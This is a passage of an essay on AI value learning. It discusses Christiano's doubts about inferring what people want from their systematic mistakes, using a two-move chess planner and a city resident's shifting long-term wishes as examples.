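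The argument still holds where people make the same mistake consistently, cannot recognise it from the result, and have no outside test that would reveal it. A learner can then reliably surpass them only if it models how they tend to go wrong. The two-move planner shows that this model can be simple, since it describes one limit and leaves out most of the player's thinking. Christiano doubts that a complete account of human imperfection would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, but a machine that corrects one kind of mistake does not need a complete account.

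The machine could also show people what they missed and let them choose again, as the signs to the old-town shop did. Someone still has to decide which changes help a person choose by her own standards and which merely influence her. Showing the chess player the third move seems to help her, but telling her that strong players would laugh at her might change her move just as reliably.

A model of human limits might not be enough either. Christiano suspects that people's decisions come from many interacting processes, and that there is no clear answer to what a person without limits would want. A chess player who studies the board for longer still wants to keep her queen. But a resident's wishes for her city in 50 years may change each time she thinks further ahead, and a model of how far ahead she thinks does not determine which of those wishes a machine should follow.
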